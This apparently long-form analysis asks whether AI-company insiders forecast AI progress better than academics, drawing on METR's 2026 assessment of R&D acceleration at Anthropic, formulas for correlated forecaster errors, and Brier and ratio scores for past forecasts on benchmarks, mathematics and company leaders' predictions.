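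Other evidence stays private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a figure above two "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. A forecaster could easily have taken the public sentence, though it wasn't false, to mean a speed-up of 1.3.

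Some people outside the companies also have inside information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR researchers gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's staff are useful here because they have seen some of what insiders see without working for the companies.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most detailed look inside a company, Anthropic, lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

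That combined test score is the public basis for the estimate that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before. The table shows how much the result depends on the analysis.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
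| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Its 80% figure for AI's share is a guess about the present, and it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

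The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely partly on the judgement of a few people who saw the unpublished evidence.

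Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, tried to check whether the result fits what Anthropic's staff say about their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If algorithms normally contribute half of the progress, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
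2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the speed-up in labour may need to be about ten times.

Staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close. The match is less impressive than it looks because the result depends heavily on how step 2 weights labour against experiments. A threefold improvement in algorithms would need only about a fivefold speed-up in labour (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2) if labour mattered twice as much as experiments, but a 27-fold speed-up if it mattered half as much.

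Staff impressions may also be unreliable by themselves. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and its own past research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. People can feel that their work is going faster, but it is difficult for them to estimate by how much.

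### Reasons not to defer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, give reasons to be cautious about insiders' forecasts even if every insider were honest and well informed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to "a separate species". In their view, the pace of change depends heavily on how quickly people and institutions adapt. An engineer who has used an unreleased model knows something valuable about what AI can do, but has no inside knowledge of how hospitals or courts will respond.

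Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) also argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. They warned that readers who adopted their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might not have understood the thesis. By the same reasoning, one very impressive model shouldn't refute it. Their position is therefore less sensitive to individual model releases than most, but also harder to test with the kind of evidence that persuades frontier staff.

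By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were taking self-improving AI more seriously than their critics might expect. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They disagree with "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will overcome every other obstacle, which they attribute to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. This matters when counting opinions, because a chief executive and a protester who both expect AI to transform everything by 2030 may have reached that view from the same assumption.

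They also question the evidence insiders see. Most tests of whether AI can improve itself use tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. METR's doubling doesn't resolve this objection, since it also concerns well-specified tasks.

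The best reply is that the obstacles to faster AI research are mostly inside AI companies, where staff can see them. A hospital that is slow to adopt AI, for example, doesn't delay a system that writes training code. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so Kapoor and colleagues can fairly ask for tests that outsiders can run.

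Cotra's reply, *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), shifts the dispute from when very capable AI will arrive to how quickly it will transform the physical world. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about extinction now expect such AI soon but think the transformation will take a very long time. She suggests imagining that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, then asking how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would make in each calendar year. One person might answer two and another a hundred, even if both had seen every unreleased model.

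It makes sense to defer a good deal to staff at frontier AI companies on how well AI will write code or run experiments in the next year, and much less on how it will then affect medicine or employment. Many of the boldest forecasts from AI companies are about these later effects.

### A hundred colleagues who agree

When many employees of one company make the same forecast, how much more it should count than a single employee's forecast depends on how much of their error is shared. Suppose each person's error has a personal part, such as a habit of rounding dates down, and a shared part, such as a mistaken belief that everyone at the company holds. Averaging many forecasts cancels out most of the personal part but none of the shared part.

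The formula used above for Anthropic's staff poll gives the number of independent forecasts that *n* equally reliable ones are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For 100 insiders whose errors have a pairwise correlation *ρ* of 0.3, this gives 100 / 30.7, or about 3. The table shows how little asking more people helps.

| Correlation of errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
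| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the errors of a group's members have a correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth at most 1/*ρ* independent forecasters, however large it is. Ten people with a correlation of 0.05 are therefore worth more than 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.3. A forecaster who has already heard from a few Anthropic employees would learn more from one person elsewhere than from another hundred Anthropic employees.

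Agreement among forecasters does not prove that their errors are highly correlated. If a hundred people look out of the window and report rain, they agree because it is raining. The formula uses the correlation between forecasters' errors, which we can measure only by comparing many forecasts with what happened. The 0.3 used here is illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real value for frontier staff.

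The formula also leaves out the possibility that insiders are individually more accurate. Suppose 100 insiders have a correlation of 0.3 and 100 outsiders, who work in many different places, have one of 0.1. The insiders' average will still be more accurate if their typical individual error is less than about 60% of the outsiders' (√(3.3/9.2) ≈ 0.6), for example less than six years when outsiders typically miss by ten.

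The two explanations can be compared by their effect on forecasting errors. Inside knowledge makes each person's error smaller, while insular culture makes the errors more alike. If academics' errors are just as alike, perhaps because they all fear looking like crackpots, academics lose their advantage, and the group with the smaller individual errors forecasts more accurately.

### People who leave and people who join

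The insider-knowledge and insular-culture explanations lead us to expect different things when people change jobs or when secrets come out. The comparison should also include self-selection, in which companies attract people who already believe in fast progress.

| If the cause is | New staff should | Former staff should | Publishing the evidence should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside knowledge | Change their dates soon after getting access | Keep their dates until their knowledge ages | Bring outsiders closer to staff |
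| Shared culture | Change slowly, with or without access | Drift as they make new friends | Leave most of the gap |
| Self-selection | Barely change | Barely change | Leave most of the gap |

Former staff provide only a limited test of the first two explanations, because someone who leaves a frontier company loses access to its models and regular contact with its staff at the same time. If their forecast then moves to a later date, either explanation would fit. The four former frontier researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views, and nobody recorded what they thought while they were employed at frontier companies.

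Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-documented case. He left OpenAI and now forecasts for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using for software. He based the change largely on public information. METR's published measurements had led him to think that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

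His timelines clearly don't depend on continued access to OpenAI's models. His colleagues may still influence them, since he now works with other people who expect advanced AI to arrive soon. A former employee who had moved to a philosophy department or a bank would provide a better test of that influence.

Kokotajlo's record also contains better evidence for inside knowledge. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported on 16 August that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. That same month, Anthropic's private estimate of the speedup was already just below two times. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but people inside Anthropic evidently knew something that would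 have surprised one of the most bullish forecasters outside it.

There is even less evidence about newcomers. No survey has asked people for their timelines before they joined a frontier company and again a year later. METR's assessors are the closest substitute, because they spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with far more access than an ordinary visitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, but that after seeing the data, most members judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

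Culture could have affected the reviewers too, since eleven weeks is long enough to pick up some of a company's attitudes. But they received no pay from Anthropic and held no shares in it, and their job was to look for faults in the company's case. They were probably also readier than most academics to believe that AI can speed up research. Sending a few sceptical professors through the same process would be very informative, particularly if they wrote down their forecasts first.

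### When the figures came out

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues had all shortened their timelines, and they named the METR report as the biggest cause. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, but now agreed with the others that it would probably arrive during 2027. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

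Other outsiders also changed their views. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. By 19 November, Croxton (2026) had brought the news to a defence audience in *'I was seriously wrong'*, with a headline that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as next year.

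Kokotajlo's date moved by at least a year in less than three months. This fits the insider knowledge explanation well, because if a company had shown its staff the same facts a few months early, they could reasonably have had much shorter timelines than equally sensible outsiders.

Fewer people reached this conclusion independently than the number of revisions suggests, though. Six people signed the AI Futures update, and they work together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, they count as about 1.3 independent forecasters. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo, Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another prominent forecaster of AI progress, for comments on her post. People who changed their minds were also more likely to write a post than people who read the METR report and kept their views.

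Lifland and colleagues reached some of their dates in ways that call for further caution. In one method, they kept their existing model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But even in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of simulated futures had that much acceleration, so the date came from the rarest cases in a model that had just failed. They acknowledge this and discuss why the model went wrong. Their simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

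Mowshowitz revised his view only slightly. He thought others should have believed the companies months earlier, because staff had been "shouting from the rooftops" that their private information pointed to short timelines. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

His complaint is partly fair. OpenAI and Anthropic had been publicly reporting faster progress, and Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before the METR report. But an insular group would make such claims publicly too. Outsiders needed someone without a stake in the company to examine the evidence, and many would have been right to change their views more in response to METR's report than to Anthropic's estimate.

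Outsiders had also followed public evidence when it was less dramatic. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, but that progress had been somewhat faster than usual, with no very large jumps. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt later expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. That was reasonable given what he could see. Mowshowitz accepts that, on public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration became clear only after METR included Anthropic's internal models.

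All these people followed AI closely before November, so their reactions don't show how a typical professor reacted. Kapoor and colleagues published their essay on the same day as the AI Futures update and still wanted independent tests. The obvious next step is to repeat Anthropic's August staff poll and ask a panel of academics the same questions. If knowledge explains most of the gap, the academics should now have moved further than the staff, who already had more of that knowledge. If the gap is still as wide among academics who have read METR's findings, the culture explanation will look much stronger.

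### Money and hiring

Frontier staff have a large financial interest in fast progress. Fortune reported on 19 November 2026 that Anthropic's share offering would make its average employee worth over $40 million. People readily believe things that make them rich, and an employee who decided that AI was about to stall would have to accept that much of this wealth might vanish. But money is a poor explanation for Anthropic's public statement in August, which made its progress sound slower than its private estimate did. The company had reason to be cautious, because its own safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. An anonymous poll that recorded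 how many shares each person held could better test whether money drives the forecasts. If it does, researchers with the same access but fewer shares should give later dates.

Self-selection could produce a large gap in forecasts even if nobody changed their mind. Interviewees at frontier companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. Suppose 20% of academics expect HLMI by 2035, and these people are four times as likely as their colleagues to take a frontier job. Half of the recruits would then expect HLMI by 2035, a gap of 30 percentage points before they start work. The recruits could still be right, since people who spotted early that larger models would keep improving had good reason to join the companies building them. But their forecasts would mostly reflect what they believed as academics. A company could test this by asking applicants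 for their timelines before showing them anything internal.

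## Scoring both groups' forecasts since 2019

A company researcher's shares or a professor's fear of ridicule may explain a forecast, but we have to compare the forecast with what happened to judge whether it was right. Enough AI forecasts have now come due to make this worthwhile. Over the past two years, the researchers who answered surveys mostly predicted progress too late, occasionally by decades, while company leaders more often predicted it too early, usually by months. We would most like to compare company researchers with academics who answered the same questions, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

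### Turning a forecast into a score

We can score a forecast only if the forecaster fixed its wording and deadline in advance, which rules out claims like "AI will soon transform science." Settling who will judge the outcome also helps. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI, it defined the arrival date as the year in which more than half the panellists would agree that AGI exists. This makes the question easy to resolve, but panellists have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

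Forecasters also need to say whether they mean what AI could do or what somebody will do with it. ESPAI counts a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not the lab wants to. Outsiders can't easily check this, so Zhang and colleagues asked in 2019 when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which is easier to check but depends partly on whether anyone tries.

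Public statements often blur the difference between forecasting what AI will be able to do and forecasting what will happen. In an exchange quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an interviewer predicted that in about two and a half years there would be billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AIs. Sam Altman replied, "I think the AI can do it sooner than that." If no such company exists by then, the interviewer will have been wrong, but Altman could still say that the AI was capable of it.

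For a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The scorer averages the result over many questions. A perfect forecaster gets 0, the worst possible one gets 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores by exaggerating. If someone privately believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is

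*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A good average score requires calibration, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. It also requires resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't.

A single question shows very little about a forecaster's accuracy, because even a well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 questions to compare language models with people, but few AI researchers have made even ten public forecasts precise enough to score.

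The Brier score also treats a near miss as a complete miss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an event that someone expects by 7 July and that happens on 14 July. A confident forecaster gets a terrible score despite being out by only a week. For forecasts of dates, it is often more useful to calculate

ratio = predicted wait ÷ actual wait.

A ratio of 2 means the forecaster expected the wait to be twice as long as it was, and a ratio of 0.5 means the event took twice as long as expected.

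### The Millennium Prize forecast

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

- predicted wait: December 2024 to 2054, or about 29 years
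- actual wait: December 2024 to September 2026, or 1.75 years
- ratio: 29 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 17

The predicted wait was about 17 times too long. The error may be even larger, because respondents were asked when a solution would be feasible, and a company may have been able to produce one before September.

The ratio of 17 is comparable only with ratios for forecasts made at about the same time, because the same predicted wait gives a higher ratio when the survey is closer to the event. Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI (Grace et al.) expected the same milestone in 27 years, and it arrived about 2.9 years after that survey, so their ratio was 27 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 9. The 2024 respondents expected a slightly longer wait, but their ratio is higher mainly because they answered a year later. Had they also said 27 years, their ratio would still have been 15.

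The Brier score gives a different impression again. In 2025, LEAP's experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, and a 60% chance by 2040. If the Navier–Stokes solution counts, the Brier scores are:

- by 2030: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64
- by 2040: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

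The first score is much worse than a coin toss and the second is better than one, although the same experts were forecasting the same event. Two groups' Brier scores are therefore comparable only if both groups faced the same deadlines.

These forecasts failed badly, but we can't attribute the failure to academia because ESPAI and LEAP both include people from industry, and neither has published scores for this question by sector.

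### Atari, poker and Angry Birds

The first AI milestones from these surveys to resolve were games. The table shows the date by which respondents gave each one a 50% chance of happening. The forecasts come from Zhang and colleagues, who reanalysed the 2016 answers alongside their own.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | Achieved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2016 | Late 2033 | March 2020 | 4.6 |
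| The same | 2019 | 2024 | March 2020 | About 10 |
| Beat top players at poker | 2016 | Mid-2021 | July 2019 | 1.6 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2016 | Mid-2020 | Not by mid-2022 | Below 0.7 |

The 2019 respondents expected the Atari result to take over four years, but it came only five or six months later. The 2016 respondents, however, were too optimistic about Angry Birds. University teams won most of the game's yearly AI competitions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that no large company had put much effort into the problem. A forecaster may therefore have correctly judged what a well-funded lab could do but wrongly assumed that one would try.

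The table makes researchers' forecasts look more conservative than they were overall. The 2016 answers implied that about four milestones on the list would be reached by the start of 2022, and only two were. The 2019 answers implied 1.65, and one was reached. Neither difference was statistically significant, but in both cases fewer milestones were reached than forecast, which is the opposite of the Atari and poker results.

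Scoring only the milestones that have been reached leaves out the slow ones. Suppose researchers expect each of ten milestones to take ten years, and the true waits are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 years. After four years, AI has reached two of them, and the forecast waits for those two were 5 and 2.5 times the true waits. Scoring only those two would suggest that the researchers expected far slower progress than occurred, even though the ten milestones will take 11 years on average. Zhang and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting how many milestones the forecasts implied would be reached by a given date.

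The Millennium Prize result is also a spectacular success that people noticed afterwards, and it covers only one of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey. We can't yet score the 17-year forecast for wiring a new house, for example, and it may turn out to be about right.

Some milestones may have been reached, but no one is sure. In 2023, respondents predicted that AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. OpenAI's mathematics papers from October 2026 suggest that this was far too long. But the 2019 version of the question required AI to come up with such theorems itself and prove them "routinely and autonomously". OpenAI gave its model a list of existing problems, so a strict judge could reasonably consider that version unresolved.

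### Benchmarks and revenue

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of these were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

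| What happened | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82 when each row is treated as a yes-or-no question. The experts did better, but both groups did much worse than someone who answered 50% every time would have.

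The superforecasters' advantage in general forecasting skill evidently didn't carry over to these AI questions. Across the whole tournament, though, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Extending the trend line might therefore predict next year's benchmark scores better than asking an expert.

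A later group forecast benchmark results much more accurately. The AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results.

| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
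| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on FrontierMath, but they expected somewhat faster progress than occurred on SWE-Bench Verified and slower progress than occurred on the other two benchmarks. They also expected only about half as much revenue as the companies had.

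Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. They were slightly less accurate than those who gave later dates, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is the best direct evidence that people with short timelines are not necessarily better at forecasting the next year.

The survey also asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of four kinds of risk. The question about persuasion became unusable when OpenAI removed that risk from its framework. OpenAI raised its ratings of the other three. The median forecasts had put the chances of those increases at 60%, 30% and 65%, for an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as for guessing 50% each time.

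Results available in 2026 make forecasters look less accurate. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, has compared many of the panel's forecasts with later results. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026, close to the 2030 forecast more than three years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public, but it scored 53% a year before that date.

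LEAP's forecasts for METR's time horizons went out of date even faster. The panel's three groups expected between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July.

Todd missed partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether AI would keep to the faster trend that began in 2024 or return to the older one, and Todd often chose a number halfway between them. That was reasonable at the time. Todd also made a more avoidable mistake about how benchmark scores grow. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, moving from 2% to 4% takes about as long as moving from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who expects 10% to become only 12% in that time will forecast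 far too little progress.

### Statements by company leaders

In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The site is unsigned and has AI models check its verdicts, so it is a weak source. But most of the world's programmers were almost certainly still writing more than 10% of their code in September 2025.

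The result is less clear if Amodei meant code at Anthropic. By autumn 2026, the company reported in its share-offering documents that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code. If Claude first reached that level then, it took about 19 months instead of the forecast maximum of six, and the ratio was about 0.3. If Claude reached it earlier, Amodei's forecast was closer. Other companies may have adopted the tools more slowly even when the models were capable enough.

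OpenAI seems to have done better with its forecast of an AI research intern by September 2026, which has a ratio of about 1. But this is a provisional hit, because the company judged its own success.

AI Forecast Ledger lists two other misses by company leaders. Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman expected AI agents to start working alongside company staff that year. Of the five predictions the site had settled by early September 2026, only one came true. Company leaders made three of the four that missed, which makes them look like poor forecasters.

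But the site collects the "loudest" predictions, so it isn't a fair sample of what leaders say. Short deadlines also come due first. We can already mark a forecast for 2025 as wrong, but we can't confirm a forecast that nothing important will happen before 2040 until that year arrives. The leaders' misses therefore accumulate early, as do slow forecasts that turned out to be very wrong.

Leaders have also been right when most researchers weren't. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics, according to Todd. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, over a year before the Navier–Stokes result.

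### Statements by academics and sceptics

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who has long criticised claims about AI, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus was clearly wrong about this forecast, but his doubts about the boldest predictions for 2025 would have scored well.

The most famous academic miss was in the other direction. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures quoted in AI Forecast Ledger.

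That number shows that Hinton's advice was bad, but it doesn't quite test his forecast. He predicted what deep learning would be able to do, and the site graded the prediction by how many radiologists had jobs. Even if AI could read scans better than people, hospitals could still need more radiologists, for instance because they order more scans or because radiologists do other work. A proper test would have compared AI with radiologists on the same scans in 2021. Hinton worked for both Google and the University of Toronto in 2016, so it would also be hard to attribute his forecast to one sector.

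So far, people who expected AI to have little effect on the wider economy have a better record. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. But adoption was faster than expected on at least one measure. Most of LEAP's forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%.

Sceptics who doubted that AI could solve famous mathematical problems were wrong, but those who doubted that it would quickly cause mass unemployment have been right. Any overall score for sceptics therefore depends on how many questions about capabilities and how many about economic effects the scorer includes.

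### Todd's ranking

Todd's October 2026 article is the widest comparison so far. It covers about 18 months and ranks forecasters roughly as follows:

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the public | Furthest behind |
| AI experts | Better, but still too slow |
| *AI 2027* | Somewhat too fast overall, and among the most accurate |
| Company leaders | Slightly too fast |

Todd suggests that when leaders said something would happen in six months, a reader who expected it in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. In terms of the ratio above, leaders' forecasts were between 0.33 and 1. "Slightly too fast" is a fair description for an error of a few months, but a wait three times as long as forecast would matter a great deal to a business that had planned around the original date.

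Forecasters outside the AI companies wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. But it underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, giving a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd adds that the scenario described the path the forecasters thought most likely, and that their median dates were later.

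Company leaders come out ahead in Todd's ranking even though nearly all their settled predictions on AI Forecast Ledger are misses, largely because the two score forecasts differently. Suppose an executive gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within six months, while a professor gives it a 5% chance and expects it in ten years. If it arrives after 12 months, the executive's prediction is a miss, but its timing was much closer than the professor's.

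| | Executive | Professor |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score at six months | 0.81 | 0.0025 |
| Predicted wait ÷ actual wait | 0.5 | 10 |

At the six-month deadline, the professor's forecast looks right and the executive's looks wrong. Six months later, the executive's forecast was off by a factor of two and the professor's by a factor of ten. Both scoring methods are valid. The first row should matter more to someone deciding whether to sign a six-month contract, and the second to someone planning a career.

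Todd's ranking is good evidence that dismissing every executive's forecast as hype would have been a mistake over this period. It is weaker evidence about how far apart the groups are, because they answered different questions. Researchers and superforecasters gave numbers on topics that a survey team had chosen, whereas leaders chose their own topics and mostly talked about the near future. People also remember some executives' statements much better than others.

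The ranking doesn't compare industry with academia either. Todd's "AI experts" include company researchers, and the company leaders are a handful of executives whose forecasts may differ from their staff's.

### No scores by sector

No published dataset appears to compare the accuracy of industry and academic AI researchers on the same questions. LEAP comes closest because its experts include both groups and answer the same questions at about the same time. Its organisers have published accuracy and forecasts for various groups over time, but apparently no table comparing the accuracy of company staff and academics.

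Such a table would probably show nearly the same scores for both groups, because *Introducing LEAP* reported that LEAP's groups of experts don't differ systematically in their forecasts. If most of LEAP's experts underestimated progress on FrontierMath, its industry professionals probably did too.

The older surveys have too little data to compare the two groups' accuracy. Zhang and colleagues planned to score their respondents as more milestones resolved, and to check whether accurate forecasters gave different dates for HLMI. But each milestone in their 2019 survey had only about 37 forecasts. Roughly a fifth of respondents worked outside academia, so only about seven of the 37 would have come from them. The 2023 ESPAI has about 250 forecasts for each task, which would be enough for a rough comparison, but the team looked up the employers of only a few hundred respondents.

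A large number of questions wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because AI benchmarks tend to rise together. A better training method can improve scores in mathematics, programming and security at once, so a person who underestimates it will be wrong on all three. The formula used earlier for colleagues who share errors applies to questions too. If errors on ten benchmark questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much evidence as

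10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent questions. A table that showed industry ahead on nine benchmarks out of ten would look decisive but would mostly show that industry had been right once.

The Forecasting Research Institute could fill much of this gap by publishing LEAP's scores by sector, with frontier staff listed separately. A fair set of questions would cover both benchmarks and outcomes that may change slowly, such as household robots, hospital use and unemployment, with several deadlines for each.

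### Why fast progress flatters early dates

Suppose Ann gives every benchmark target an 80% chance of being reached on time, and Bob gives every one a 40% chance. Neither knows anything about the individual benchmarks. AI reaches nine out of ten targets on time if progress is fast, and three out of ten if progress is slow.

| Average Brier score | Ann (80%) | Bob (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast period, 9 of 10 reached | 0.10 | 0.34 |
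| Slow period, 3 of 10 reached | 0.46 | 0.22 |

Ann looks far more skilled than Bob after a period of fast progress but less skilled after a slow one, even though only the speed of progress has changed.

AI has progressed quickly in this period, so anyone who habitually forecasts early dates was going to score well. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, was still rising faster than its earlier trend in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They also report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

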